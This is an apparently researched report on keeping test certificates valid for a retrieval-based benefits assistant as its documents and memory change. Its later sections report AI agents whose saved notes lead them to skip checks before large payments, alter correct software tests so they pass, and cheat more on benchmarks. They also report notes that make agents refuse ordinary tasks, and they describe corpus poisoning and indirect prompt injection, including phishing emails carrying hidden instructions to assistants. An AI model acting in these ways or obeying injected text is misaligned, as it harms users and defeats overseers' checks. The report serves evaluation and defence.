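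A sealed audit in March tests the assistant on March's questions and documents. The certificate based on it applies to April, so the office still has to assume that April will be similar or rely on its monitor to detect any change.

### Passing by luck at a renewal

An office whose certificate expires has to test again, and frequent tests give a bad system more chances to pass. Suppose an assistant's failure rate is exactly at the limit, which is too high for a certificate, and it has a 5% chance of passing each test. Its chance of passing at least once in n tests is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 46% after a year of monthly renewals, 71% after two years and 95% after five. A supplier that can retake a failed test the next day could reach the same probabilities in weeks.

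The danger comes mainly from systems close to the limit. In deVadoss's simulation, when systems failed 8% of the time against a limit of 5%, repeating the same test 24 times produced a false certificate in only 0.02% of sequences. The original plan included only these clearly bad systems, and deVadoss added borderline ones after the first run because the 8% systems could not show the effect.

One solution is to halve the permitted chance of passing a bad system at each renewal, starting at 2.5%, then 1.25%, and so on. These chances can never add up to more than 5%, but the test soon becomes too strict for good systems. If the test has 400 questions and the limit on the assistant's error rate is 5%, the assistant may get 11 wrong at the first test but only 2 at the fifteenth. An assistant that gets 2% of answers wrong is well within the limit, but it would pass the fifteenth test only about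 1% of the time.

Another solution, called α-investing, treats the permitted error as a budget. Each test spends some of it and each success earns some back, so a company with sound systems can keep renewing while one that keeps failing runs out. This limits the proportion of certificates that are false, not the chance of ever issuing one. In the simulation, each sequence had 24 renewals, and 30% of the systems were exactly at the limit:

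| Method | Sequences with a false certificate | False certificates as a share of all (approximate) | Sound systems certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same test each time | 23% | 1.6% | 94% |
| Halving | 1% | 0.3% | 21% |
| α-investing | 34% | 2.7% | 92% |

By these figures, α-investing did slightly worse on every count than repeating the same test. Its advantage is that its guarantee also holds when most of the systems are bad. If every system were at the limit, repeating the same test would keep producing certificates, all false, whereas the α-investing budget would tend to run out.

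A company could also try to get a new error budget by splitting one assistant into several and certifying each separately. To prevent this, a regulator can set one error budget for the whole company and let the company divide it among its systems.

### Where the library fits

The configuration in deVadoss's definition includes prompts, tools and memory, but the paper does not discuss document libraries. The difficulty they create is this report's inference from the definition.

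If the library belongs to the fixed configuration, every edit changes the fingerprint and voids the claim, even a spelling correction. Security certifiers already take this strict approach. TrustCB, which certifies products under a Dutch security scheme, limits one such certificate to a specific version of the product in the configuration that evaluators examined. That works for products that change a few times a year. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* describes the usual assumption that a test covers a fixed object and remains valid until the next separate update. GOV.UK Chat's library changes daily, so a claim that included the library would last less than a day. With the halving method, daily renewals would exclude nearly all sound assistants in about two weeks. The problem is even clearer for saved notes,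 because the definition explicitly includes memory. Read literally, it means that saving a note voids an assistant's certificate.

If the library is instead treated as part of the conditions, edits don't void the claim, but someone has to describe the range of libraries it covers. The calculation also requires the frequency of each kind of library. One kind might be a library where a memo gives the new rate but the old page is still there. The office could estimate from its edit history how often that happens. It cannot do the same for hostile emails, because an attacker can read the certificate and then write something outside the range.

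A certificate that covers a range of libraries also needs a sample of libraries, because three hundred correct answers from the March library are evidence about that library only. Suppose the office has 12 monthly versions from the past year, and the assistant stays within its failure limit on all of them. Even if each test were perfectly accurate and the versions were a random sample, the office could be 95% confident only that fewer than 22% of such versions would break the limit. Getting that figure below 5% would take 59 versions, or nearly five years' worth. Consecutive versions also share most of their pages, so they provide weaker evidence than a random sample would.

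It may be better to make the claim depend on how the office maintains the library. An American airworthiness certificate, one of deVadoss's comparisons, stays in effect only while the aircraft is maintained according to the rules. The assistant's certificate could similarly hold only while officials approve every edit, remove conflicting text within a day and add no new sources. Software could check some of these conditions every night, and nobody would have to predict the text of next year's guidance. The office would still be assuming that well-maintained libraries produce similar failure rates, and would have to test that on old versions.

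Documents can change during an audit too. *The Last Human Gate* (2026), which is about automating project reviews, requires a contract to specify in advance whether the reviewer freezes one version of the evidence, repeats the affected checks or reopens the review. A sealed audit can avoid freezing the library if its markers judge each answer by the rules in force that day.

### Certificates that cover a period

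Auditors of computer services already distinguish between assessments on a single date and assessments over a period. SOC 2 reports describe a service company's controls, such as those on who can access its systems. According to Kahn Litwin's *SOC 2 Type 1 vs Type 2*, the auditor in a Type 1 report gives an opinion on the design of the controls on a specific date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a stated period. In an example from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, an auditor might sample employees who left during that period and confirm that each one lost access. Many first reports cover three months, and the Cloud Security Alliance's *What Should the Scope Period Be for My SOC 2 Type 2* describes annual 12-month reports as the best practice after that.

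A Type 2 report on the benefits office could show that officials had approved the edits in a sample from the past year. That would be useful evidence for a certificate that depends on maintenance. But the report would cover only a past period, and it would measure whether staff followed the controls, not how many answers were wrong.

AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, comes closer because it requires repeated tests of the agent itself. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup, launched it in 2025. The text of the standard, which accompanies AIUC's *Response to Consultation* from July 2026, requires outside experts to test the agent at least every three months for problems such as invented answers and unauthorised actions. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which discloses a conflict of interest, says the agent has to meet set benchmarks in these tests. An auditor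 also reviews the controls each year.

A policy library can change between quarterly tests. If testers examined the benefits assistant on 1 March and 1 June, it could give carers the old earnings limit for eight weeks between the tests. AIUC partly addresses this in its advice to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. AIUC counts retrieval sources as part of the system under assessment and lists a change of sources among the events that should prompt a reassessment. It prefers to retest only the affected parts if the institution can show that the rest is unaffected. Under AIUC's general test, an edit within an existing source would also count if it could reasonably alter the risk or an earlier conclusion, as a new benefit rate easily could.

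Commercial incentives may weaken the certificate. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* points out that the vendor decides which agent to certify and chooses the auditor, while AIUC writes the framework, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the related insurance. Zeltser compares this to credit rating agencies, which took payment from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that losses on certified agents would cost AIUC money. That is a fair point about harms that lead to insurance claims, but a carer who is wrongly told "no" and never applies may never discover the loss.

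A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes it as covering a system from development until after release. A living, or dynamic, safety case changes as new evidence arrives. The benefits office might argue that its assistant gives current rates because the library has no outdated pages, the retriever finds the right page and the model quotes it correctly. After an edit, the office would have to recheck the library and the retriever, but it could keep its evidence about how faithfully the model quotes a page. By contrast, a conformance claim that includes the library would lapse as a whole.

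Keeping such an argument current is difficult, though. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) left it to later research to work out when and how developers should update a case after release. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) still lists major obstacles, including an overload of evidence from live systems and a lack of common standards and tools. A safety case also doesn't need to include a failure rate or an end date, although it could use a conformance claim as part of its evidence.

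### Cost, and buyers who see only the seal

A monthly certificate needs a new audit every month, and marking 400 answers at five minutes each takes 33 hours. The office may already be marking 20 live answers a day, or 600 a month, and those would be enough for the audit if the choice of answers were sealed and the markers independent. The formal process around the marking is harder to speed up. In *What is AIUC-1?*, written for the accredited auditor Schellman, Sigman (2026) says an AIUC-1 audit typically takes four to eight weeks. A 30-day certificate would nearly always expire before auditors finished the next audit of that length.

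Guarantees for small groups require more marking. Suppose 5% of questions concern Carer's Allowance, and the assistant gets 15% of those wrong but only 2% of the rest. By deVadoss's calculation, an audit of 400 answers would still certify the assistant against a 5% limit 63% of the time. A separate guarantee for carers needs 312 answers about their allowance, so an auditor who samples all topics in proportion would have to mark 6,240 answers, which would take 520 hours. If software can reliably sort the questions by topic first, people need to mark only the 312, which takes 26 hours.

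The other difficulty is that buyers may read the certificate as a promise. A 5% error limit allows a service that gives 2,000 answers a day to get up to 100 wrong, and it gives no assurance about any particular answer. AIUC warns that certification should not imply a guarantee of safety, and TrustCB's certificate disclaims any endorsement or warranty, but most users never open the documents that contain these warnings.

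*Record Sufficiency* requires records of decisions to state what they do not establish. A conformance claim could likewise state what it does not cover, such as rule changes after 5 April and emails written to deceive the assistant. Carers would need to see those exclusions on the page where they type their questions, along with the expiry date and a way to reach a caseworker.

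## How much ordinary document change alters results

The five views rest partly on different guesses about how much ordinary edits change results. If a year of routine changes hardly affected the benefits assistant's results, the office could test it once and rely on the result until the next annual review, but it would need one of the more demanding arrangements if a month of edits could double the failure rate. Researchers have measured the effect of routine change in several ways, and their results at first seem to conflict.

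### Search rankings that held up

The best evidence that results carry over comes from software documentation. Kuissi and colleagues took 203 questions that programmers had asked on Stack Overflow about LangChain, a toolkit for building applications on language models, and 640 key facts that an AI model had extracted from the answers. They looked for each fact in snapshots of ten code repositories taken in October 2024 and October 2025.

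The repositories changed a great deal in that year. LangChain's own shrank from 11,037 passages to 3,628. Even so, the repositories still supported all but one of the 640 facts, so 202 of the 203 questions remained fully answerable. LangChain's share of the supporting passages fell from 51% to 25%, partly because rival toolkits had started to document the same tasks.

The order of the search methods also changed little. Kuissi and colleagues compared 14 methods using Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that kept their order minus the share that switched. When the methods were ranked by the share of relevant passages found in the top 50 results, tau was 0.978, so only one of the 91 pairs switched. When they were ranked by the share of key facts covered by the top 20, tau was 0.692, so 14 pairs switched.

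An office choosing between two search tools could therefore probably trust a year-old comparison, though the old scores themselves are less reliable. Twelve of the 14 methods did worse on the study's main ranking score when tested on the newer snapshot, and the keyword method BM25 fell by nearly a fifth, from 0.228 to 0.187.

A question could also count as "answerable" on the basis of outdated information, because the key facts came from the old answers. A passage counted as support if it contained the old fact, whether or not that fact was still correct in 2025. For example, if LangChain had changed a command but an old page elsewhere still gave the previous one, the question would count as answerable. A rival's instructions may also be no use to someone who has to use LangChain.

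### Stable leaders with falling scores

LongEval is an annual competition that tests how well search systems hold up over time. Cancellieri, El-Ebshihy and colleagues (2025), in *LongEval at CLEF 2025*, describe a round with 45 submissions for web search. Teams built their systems with data from the French search engine Qwant that ended in February 2023, then ran them unchanged on monthly snapshots from March to August. The organisers judged relevance from the results that users had clicked. These are some of the nDCG scores for the top ten results:

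| System | March | May | August | March to August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team RACOON's first run | 0.546 | 0.452 | 0.368 | −33% |
| Baseline using past relevance records | 0.529 | 0.498 | 0.374 | −29% |
| Team RISE | 0.487 | 0.484 | 0.381 | −22% |
| BM25 keyword search | 0.282 | 0.293 | 0.254 | −10% |

The ranking was again fairly stable. Tau between March and August was 0.893, so only about one pair of systems in 20 switched places. But scores fell, and the top systems' scores fell the most. RACOON's lead over plain keyword search shrank by more than half, from 0.264 in March to 0.114 in August.

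Changed documents are only part of the explanation, because the questions and clicks changed too. A harder set of questions in August could explain a drop across all systems, but it explains less convincingly why the leaders lost so much more than BM25. RACOON's run and the second system in the table both used records of which pages had been relevant in earlier months, and those records probably became less useful as the pages and questions changed.

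Rankings were much less stable in the competition's other task, searching scientific papers. Between late 2024 and January 2025 tau was 0.500, so about a quarter of the pairs of systems switched order. The system that came first in January scored 0.292, after scoring 0.102 on the earlier snapshot. Some of this is probably noise, since the earlier test had 99 questions and the later one 492.

Past rounds don't show a standard rate of decay either, since average scores rose in the 2023 competition and fell in 2024. Cancellieri and colleagues also noted in their plan for the 2025 round that the systems whose scores changed least over time had not been the best, so a buyer who wants both accuracy and stability has to measure both.

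### Old facts beside new ones

Search scores measure whether the right passage turned up, but not what the model does when an outdated passage turns up with it, as usually happens after someone adds a memo and leaves the old page in place. Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *HOH*. They compared monthly copies of Wikipedia, found sentences in which a fact had changed, and had a language model write a question about each change, with the old and new answers.

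For the main comparison they gave a model one passage with the current answer and six that were on a similar subject but didn't help. Then they replaced one of the six with the outdated version of the fact. A right answer scored 1, an admission of ignorance 0 and a wrong answer −1, with the average shown here as a percentage:

| Model | Current passage and six unhelpful ones | Current passage, one outdated, five unhelpful |
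|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 88.0 | 63.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.9 | 49.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 70.2 | 33.4 |

For the largest model, wrong answers rose from 4.6% to 15.9%, even though the prompt included the current date, the date of each passage, and an instruction to prefer the latest information. Putting the newest passages first raised the largest model's score to 75.1 but lowered Qwen's to −2.8, which means Qwen gave more wrong answers than right ones. An office would have to test any such fix on its own model.

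Filtering out old pages before they reach the model is difficult too. When the search engine ignored dates, its top five results included a current page for 87% of questions and an outdated one for 88%. Favouring newer pages reduced the share of questions with an outdated page to 50%, but it also reduced the share with a current page to 70%.

These models date from 2024, and a stronger one would probably do better when given both versions. Newer models can still be misled, though. GPT-5.5 abandoned medical answers after reading one outdated document. More importantly, every question in the benchmark concerns a fact that changed, so the results show how much damage an outdated passage does when it is present, but not how often one is present. *NuggetIndex* (2026) gives a rough idea for Wikipedia. For questions about facts that vary over time, 83.8% of the statements retrieved by one search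 method were valid at the date of the question, so roughly one in six was not.

### A product that retires old facts

*Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (Yadav, 2026) reports a much larger effect. It compares ordinary RAG with MemStrata, a memory system for AI agents that Yadav makes, on four kinds of change in software projects, such as renamed functions and new configuration values. Ordinary RAG answered 20% to 47% of the questions correctly, and MemStrata answered 95% to 100%. RAG often declined to answer when the test allowed it. When it had to choose an answer, it gave the old value 15% to 40% of the time.

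MemStrata stores a simple fact as a subject, a relation and a value. If a new fact has the same subject and relation but a different value, the software retires the old one. For example, "Carer's Allowance, weekly earnings limit, £204" would replace "Carer's Allowance, weekly earnings limit, £196", and the assistant would never receive the old figure. Similarity scores can't identify which facts to replace. In Yadav's sample, contradictions of stored facts were on average slightly more similar to the original (0.812) than restatements were (0.800), because changing one number alters a sentence less than rewording it does.

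The comparison favours MemStrata, however. Yadav removed every sign of which version was newer, so ordinary RAG had no dates to use, while MemStrata had a record of the order in which the facts arrived. A policy library normally has dates. Each test also had only 20 to 30 scenarios, so even a perfect score would be weak evidence, as with the office's freshness probes. The scenarios came from templates with a single changing value, and the answering model was small. Yadav acknowledges that recognising the same fact in untidy prose is the hard part. A memo that refers to "the amount in regulation 8" (an invented example) would test this well.

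Removing old text can itself cause errors when a question is about the past. A carer appealing a decision from March needs the limit that applied in March. *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG* (2026) tests for this problem using questions about French tax law that each specify a date. It compares a library that contains only the current tax code with one that returns the version in force on that date.

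### Edits that remove or reword the answer

In *RARE*, Zeng, Cao and colleagues (2025) used documents closer to those in a benefits library: company filings, economic surveys and reports on American housing programmes. They deleted the answer from a passage, reworded the passage by translating it into another language and back, or replaced it with real search results. If a model could answer correctly without the passage, it was supposed to keep giving that answer. Otherwise, it was supposed to answer when the passage allowed it and say that the information was missing when it didn't.

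Across nine models, the share of responses that met this standard ranged from 36% to 51%, with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 at 44%. The documents were recent and their facts do change quickly, but the edits were artificial. The researchers deleted the answer instead of comparing dated versions, and such a deletion is more drastic than most edits. The figures therefore don't show how often answers would fail after a normal month of editing. They are most relevant to cases where a colleague tidies a page and removes a paragraph that turns out to matter. The office would then want the assistant to notice the gap, and these models often didn't.

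### When the answer key is out of date

An answer key that nobody revises can lead a grader to reject right answers and accept wrong ones, as in the benefits office's March test. A key can go out of date within weeks. One question in *HOH* is which team the basketball player Russell Westbrook plays for. Wikipedia listed his team as the Los Angeles Clippers on 1 July 2024 and as the Denver Nuggets a month later.

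An outdated answer key can reverse a comparison between two systems. Suppose the benefits office has 400 test questions, and the April changes alter the right answers to 20 of them. Two assistants each get 12 of the other 380 wrong. One has picked up all the new rates, and the other still gives the old ones. With the old key, the outdated assistant scores 97% and the updated one 92%, when the correct scores are the other way round.

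| Assistant | Wrong by the March key | Wrong by the revised key |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the new rates | 32 (8%) | 12 (3%) |
| Gives the old rates | 12 (3%) | 32 (8%) |

If the office used the March key, it would keep the assistant that misinforms carers and reject the one that works. Both sets of scores would look normal, with nothing to suggest that the key was at fault.

Ouyang and colleagues avoid the problem by keeping each old answer with the dates when it was correct. The office could do the same by recording £196 as the right answer until 5 April 2026 and £204 from 6 April. Software could then report outdated answers separately from other mistakes, so staff would know to look for an old page instead of a fault in the model.

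### Why the findings differ

The studies seem to conflict mostly because they measured different things. Failure rates can rise enough to breach a contract without changing how the systems rank. If every system's failure rate rose by 5 percentage points, the ranking would stay the same and tau would be exactly 1, but an assistant certified at under 5% might now exceed that limit. This is acceptable to researchers who want to know which method is better, but the benefits office has already chosen its assistant and needs to know how often it is wrong.

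Answer quality can also fall while a search score stays the same. In the main test in *HOH*, the prompt always included the passage with the current answer. A search score based only on whether that passage was retrieved would have been perfect in both columns of the table, even though the answers got much worse.

Average accuracy hides results on individual questions. Ning and Li found that many answers changed while accuracy hardly moved. The question about earning £200 a week may be the only one that matters to the carer, but it is one of 400 in the office's test, so getting it wrong adds only a quarter of a percentage point to the failure rate.

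The effect of document change also depends on the subject. Programmers keep using old versions of software for years, so an old answer about software often still works. But an answer that gives a benefit rate becomes wrong the day the rate changes, and many rates change on the same day.

In *HOH*, adding an outdated passage raised the largest model's rate of wrong answers by about 11 percentage points. As a rough estimate, if one question in 20 concerned a fact that had just changed, and the old page was still there each time, the overall failure rate would rise by about half a point, which most tests would not detect. But in the example conformance claim, 60% of questions in the declared mix of use were about benefit rates. If all those rates changed in April and the old pages stayed in place, the same estimate gives a rise of nearly 7 points, enough on its own to exceed a 5% limit. If the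 new rates never reached the model, the rise could be far larger.

Ordinary document change is usually too small to invalidate a test, except at predictable times when many facts change together and the old text remains. This supports testing the library around known dates more than testing every edit. It is less reassuring for the web, where nobody announces the dates.

### Harmless documents and refusals

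Tests before release check whether a model refuses dangerous requests as well as whether its answers are right. Harmless documents can affect refusals too. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, put more than 5,000 harmful questions to eleven models, with and without five paragraphs from Wikipedia. Eight models behaved markedly differently with the documents, mostly for the worse. Llama 3 8B gave unsafe answers 0.3% of the time without documents and 9.2% with them.

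About 95% of the retrieved sets contained no harmful answer, and with those sets alone Llama 3 8B still gave unsafe answers 7.9% of the time, so dangerous paragraphs were not the main cause. Sometimes the model put harmless information to harmful use, such as turning a text about police tracking vehicles by GPS into advice on escaping a pursuit. At other times it added dangerous details from its own training, although it was instructed to use only the documents. An and colleagues suspect that a request to summarise sources does not resemble the requests that developers train models to refuse. The effect varied widely between models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave unsafe answers only 0.7% of the time with safe documents.

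A later experiment got partly different results. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, chose the documents themselves instead of using a search engine. They gave five small open models 346 harmful questions with no documents, with a Wikipedia article that contained the answer, with related articles that did not, or with random articles on safe subjects. Related articles without the answer clearly raised the rate of unsafe responses for only one model, Qwen 2.5 7B. Random articles made every model safer.

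The two studies may have reached different results simply because they used different models and questions. Some of the paragraphs An and colleagues counted as safe may also have been more useful to a wrongdoer than their AI judges rated them. The claim that harmless documents weaken refusals is therefore best limited to some models. Both studies found that a safety test without documents doesn't predict how the model behaves with them, which is the point that matters for evaluation.

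The largest effect in the later study came from articles that contained the answer. Llama 3.1 8B accurately answered 6% of the harmful questions without documents and 41% with such an article. The articles came from an ordinary encyclopedia, and nobody had planted them. Indira Saravanan and Fraser also distinguish between a model refusing because a request is dangerous and refusing because it can't find the information. With random documents, more of the refusals were due to missing information, and these stop once someone adds a page that contains it.

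Suppose someone asks the benefits assistant how to hide earnings from the office. In March the library has nothing on the subject, so the assistant replies that it can't find an answer, and the tester records a refusal. In May a colleague uploads training material for fraud investigators that describes the common tricks. The assistant may now summarise them for anyone who asks. To avoid this mistake, the tester should check that the assistant still refuses when given a document that contains the answer before counting the refusal.

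### Notes that an agent writes for itself

An assistant's saved notes change with each use. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, let a coding agent work through three rounds of ordinary software repairs and save general strategies from that work as notes. They then asked it to write harmful code. The agent refused 99.4% of the requests without the notes and 54.4% with them, and the share of requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The underlying model, Qwen3-Coder, was the same throughout.

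In real use, it is harder to tell whether an assistant's notes cause its failures. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested an email assistant on an Enron mailbox from the months before the energy company collapsed. Violations, such as leaking private information, increased over time, but they also increased for an assistant with no memory, because the emails were becoming more numerous and more sensitive. Anyone looking only at monthly incident counts would have mistaken the effect of the changing emails for an effect of memory.

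To solve this, they save copies of the memory at different stages and test the assistant on the same messages with each copy, without letting it save anything new. They attribute a violation to memory only if the assistant replies unsafely with its notes and safely without them, and the unsafe content came from the notes. By this stricter measure, violations still tended to rise as harmless notes accumulated. In one case, an email thread corrected a postcode, but the assistant used the old one from its memory. This is the same error as in the Carer's Allowance example, except that the outdated information was in the assistant's memory.

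*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) found that saved notes had large effects on recent models. The researchers gave agents small coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When the agent asked for permission, the user told it not to keep asking, and the agent saved a note about this. The researchers then loaded the note into a new session with a high-stakes task that called for checking first, such as a large payment. Without notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 acted unsafely in fewer than 1% of runs. With notes, they did so in 35% to 81% of runs, depending on the model and type of task.

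One reason is that the agents turned a remark about one chore into a general rule. An AI judge rated 93% of 599 notes as broader than what the user had said. Loading the original conversation instead of a note usually did less harm, but the rates were still between 10% and 60%, so careful wording alone would not solve the problem. Inspecting the notes would not solve it either, because the judge's ratings of their breadth did not consistently predict how often the agent went wrong. The office would have to test the assistant with its notes loaded.

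In another of their experiments, agents repaired software tests that still expected an outdated result, which was the right thing to do, and saved notes on how they had done it. When they later met correct tests that had caught a real fault, agents with these notes tended to change those tests too. On a benchmark where the only way to pass is to cheat, Claude Opus 4.8 cheated 29% of the time without notes and 74% with them, while Claude Fable 5's rate hardly changed.

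Liang and colleagues deliberately chose later tasks to which the notes did not apply, so these rates show how badly things can go wrong but don't measure how often that happens. Notes can also make an agent too cautious. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), agents that had saved examples of their own refusals became safer but completed fewer legitimate tasks. A benefits assistant with such notes might start turning away carers with ordinary questions.

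Of the ordinary changes in this section, saved notes give the strongest reason to consider an earlier test invalid, because their effects are large, appear in recent models, and occur without an attacker. A test with an empty memory only measures the assistant's behavior at the start of use, before notes accumulate.

### A study that could settle the question

None of these studies followed a deployed system through a year of normal edits to its own documents. GOV.UK Chat would be a good subject because it draws on a single body of official guidance. Researchers could save a dated copy of that guidance every month for a year, with extra copies just before and after the April changes, and run the same version of the system on each copy.

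Detecting a small change in the failure rate between two copies would require a large set of questions. Suppose that, out of 400 questions, 12 answers become wrong and 4 become right, so the failure rate rises by 2 percentage points. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time. With 1,000 questions and the same proportions, 30 answers would become wrong and 10 right, and that figure would fall to about 0.2%. Asking each of the 1,000 questions twice per copy, as in Ning and Li's audit, would produce 24,000 answers across twelve copies, although many would be identical and identical answers would need marking only once.

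For every copy, benefits specialists would write a new answer key with the dates on which each answer was valid. They would mark the answers without knowing which copy had produced them, and rate each mistake by the harm it could do, so giving an old telephone number would no longer count the same as telling an eligible carer not to apply. The researchers would use a separate set of dangerous requests to check whether refusals had weakened. If the system saved notes, they would also run every test with the notes removed, as Al-Tawaha and colleagues did.

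The kind of testing the office needs depends on the pattern of serious mistakes. If they varied no more between months than between repeated runs, an annual test would be enough for a library like this one. If they clustered in the weeks after a rate change, the office could test then and save money the rest of the year. If they appeared at unpredictable times, after small edits that nobody thought important, the office would have to keep marking live answers to catch them.

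## How far hostile documents undermine a test result

Colleagues who edit a policy library make unintentional mistakes, so last year's mistakes are a reasonable guide to next year's. But someone who wants the benefits assistant to fail can read its test report and then write a document that the test didn't cover. Snapshot tests, live monitoring and expiring certificates all use an average over a sample of documents or answers. Advocates of fixed limits object that this average doesn't predict how the assistant will handle a document that somebody wrote to make it fail.

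How far hostile documents undermine a test result depends on what the office wants to claim. A few hostile documents hardly affect whether "fewer than 5% of answers are wrong" is true, but a single one can disprove "the assistant never sends out a claimant's file".

### False facts and hidden orders

Corpus poisoning works by supplying false information. Suppose someone steals a colleague's password and changes the earnings limit on a page in the library to £150. The assistant will then tell a carer who earns £180 that they don't qualify. The page contains no instructions, so a model that ignored every instruction in its documents would still give the wrong answer.

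Indirect prompt injection works by placing instructions to the model in text it retrieves. The model receives the officer's request and the retrieved text as one stream, and nothing in that stream reliably marks which part contains instructions it should follow. The damage an injected instruction can do if the model follows it depends on the assistant's tools.

Either attack fails if the hostile text never reaches the model. A hostile web page, for example, has to rank well in a search.

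### One document in a million

Suppose one document in a million is hostile, and a test puts 400 questions to a system that reads ten documents for each. The test covers 4,000 documents, and its chance of including at least one hostile document is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^4,000 ≈ 0.4%

A large search service that reads ten million documents a day will read about ten hostile ones. Testers could do everything properly, find no attacks and still release a service that receives several on its first day. To have a 95% chance of finding even one, their tests would have to cover about three million documents, which means asking 300,000 questions.

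Smaller services encounter fewer hostile chunks. If the benefits assistant gives 2,000 answers a day from five chunks each, it reads 10,000 chunks a day and would retrieve a hostile one about every 100 days.

A lucky test that did include a hostile document would barely register it. Let r₀ be the failure rate with ordinary documents, h the share of answers for which a hostile document reaches the model, and s the chance that the attack then works. The overall failure rate is

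r = (1 − h) × r₀ + h × s

If r₀ is 3%, h is one in 100,000 and every attack succeeds, r is 3.001%. This average accurately measures how often the assistant is wrong, but it would be the same whether the extra failure was a wrong telephone number or a leaked medical record.

### An attacker who picks the topic

A retriever selects the passages closest to the question, so an attacker can target a particular question by writing a passage close to it. The calculation above leaves this out because it assumes that hostile documents are scattered at random through everything the system reads.

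If a library of 700,000 chunks contained one hostile chunk, an assistant that drew 10,000 chunks a day at random would meet it about once every 70 days. But an attacker could write that chunk to match questions about carers' earnings, which make up 1% of enquiries. If it reached the top five every time, 20 people a day would get an answer based on it. That is 1,400 times the random rate, even though the share of hostile text in the library is the same.

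Targeting an attack at one topic also changes its effect on the average failure rate. If an attack succeeded on all questions about Carer's Allowance, which make up 5% of enquiries, the overall failure rate would rise from 3% to about 7.9%, and a claim that it is below 5% would be false.

An early experiment showed that a few false texts can mislead a system even when its collection is very large. In *PoisonedRAG* (2024), Zou, Geng and colleagues added five false texts for each targeted question to collections of several million, or roughly one in a million. The systems gave the attackers' chosen answer about 90% of the time. The experiment assumed that the attacker could already write to the collection, and the retriever passed on five passages by default, so all five could be false. In that case, the majority voting used in certified defences would not help, because every vote would be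 based on a false text.

The models in that experiment are now old, but a single bad document can still mislead newer ones, as GPT-5.5's medical answers showed.

Testers could respond by asking about every topic. With 400 random questions, they have a 98% chance of asking at least one about a topic that makes up 1% of enquiries. If the attacker chooses a question that only one person in 10,000 asks, the chance falls to 4%, while the assistant still gets that question about once every five days. Even a test that included the question would miss the attack if the attacker published the document a week after the test.

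When an AI system reads email, the attacker decides how many hostile messages arrive, on which day and in whose mailbox. Because none of this is random, a test has no stable rate of hostile messages to estimate.

### Counting hidden instructions on the web

Several groups have counted injections in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched whole pages and their headers, technical information that web servers send with pages but browsers don't display. In *Prompt injection in HTTP headers*, Andrews (2026) searched only headers. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* examined files in which websites describe themselves to AI systems, and Andrews's company, Signals Corps, later did the same.

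| Search | What it covered | Injections found |
|---|---|---|
| Khodayari and colleagues | 1.2 billion pages from October 2025 | 12,075, on 9,676 pages |
| Andrews | Headers from 217 million responses, September 2026 | Attempts by 30 sites |
| Common Crawl | 584,107 llms.txt files, July 2026 | A few |
| Signals Corps | llms.txt responses from 113,457 sites | 2 |

The first row gives a rate of about eight hostile pages per million. At that rate, a test of 4,000 random pages would have a 3% chance of including at least one, and a service that read ten million pages a day would read about 80 hostile ones daily.

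Those pages came from only 285 of 24.8 million hosts. In the full dataset, which adds results from two other search tools, 54 templates account for 95% of the injections. In the Common Crawl data, site operators had placed about four in five of the injections, while comments and other user contributions made up less than 2%. An assistant restricted to government sites might never encounter an injection, while one that often visits an affected site could encounter the same one every day.

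Most of the attempts are also crude. The full dataset contains 15,387 injections, and the largest group, 8,894 of them, is meant to spoil the output of AI systems, usually by making them produce nonsense. Thousands more are instructions not to reuse the content or attempts to make AI systems reveal themselves as bots. Only 13 are attempts to extract secrets. In Andrews's scan, 22 of the 30 sites contained pranks. The few with injections meant to trigger a real action needed an agent able to carry it out, such as one with access to a database.

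Google reached a similar view from its own search of Common Crawl, which found pranks, promotion and attempts to keep AI systems away, but few advanced attacks. Google gave no overall rate, but reported that detections in its malicious category rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

### What the searches miss

These counts are lower bounds. Khodayari and colleagues searched for 3,963 known phrases and checked the matches by hand. They rejected more than half of the matches from Common Crawl because the page was only discussing injection or had another innocent reason to contain the words. The search would miss attacks in a language other than English, in new words or in a picture, as well as anything behind a login.

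A website can also show AI agents a different page from the one it shows an archive's crawler. Andrews found 139 sites whose headers recorded whether the server had classified the visitor as an AI bot, and 136 of them had classified the crawler correctly. Nothing suggests that these sites were hiding attacks, but recognising bots is the first step in showing them a different page. Andrews recommends checking important sites using the agent's own identification.

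None of these searches covered corpus poisoning, which would be much harder to count. An injection usually contains telltale phrases, but a sentence with a false earnings limit looks like one with the correct limit, so only someone who knows the right figure can notice the error.

### Emails to an assistant

Nobody seems to have published a comparable rate for email. In October 2026 the security company Barracuda described a phishing campaign that targeted both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that each message carried a conventional lure for the recipient, a password-protected attachment, and hidden text that could make an assistant describe the email as legitimate or urgent. The sample came from a public-sector domain and had a trusted spam score, so a filter based on sender reputation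 would probably have let it through. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was.

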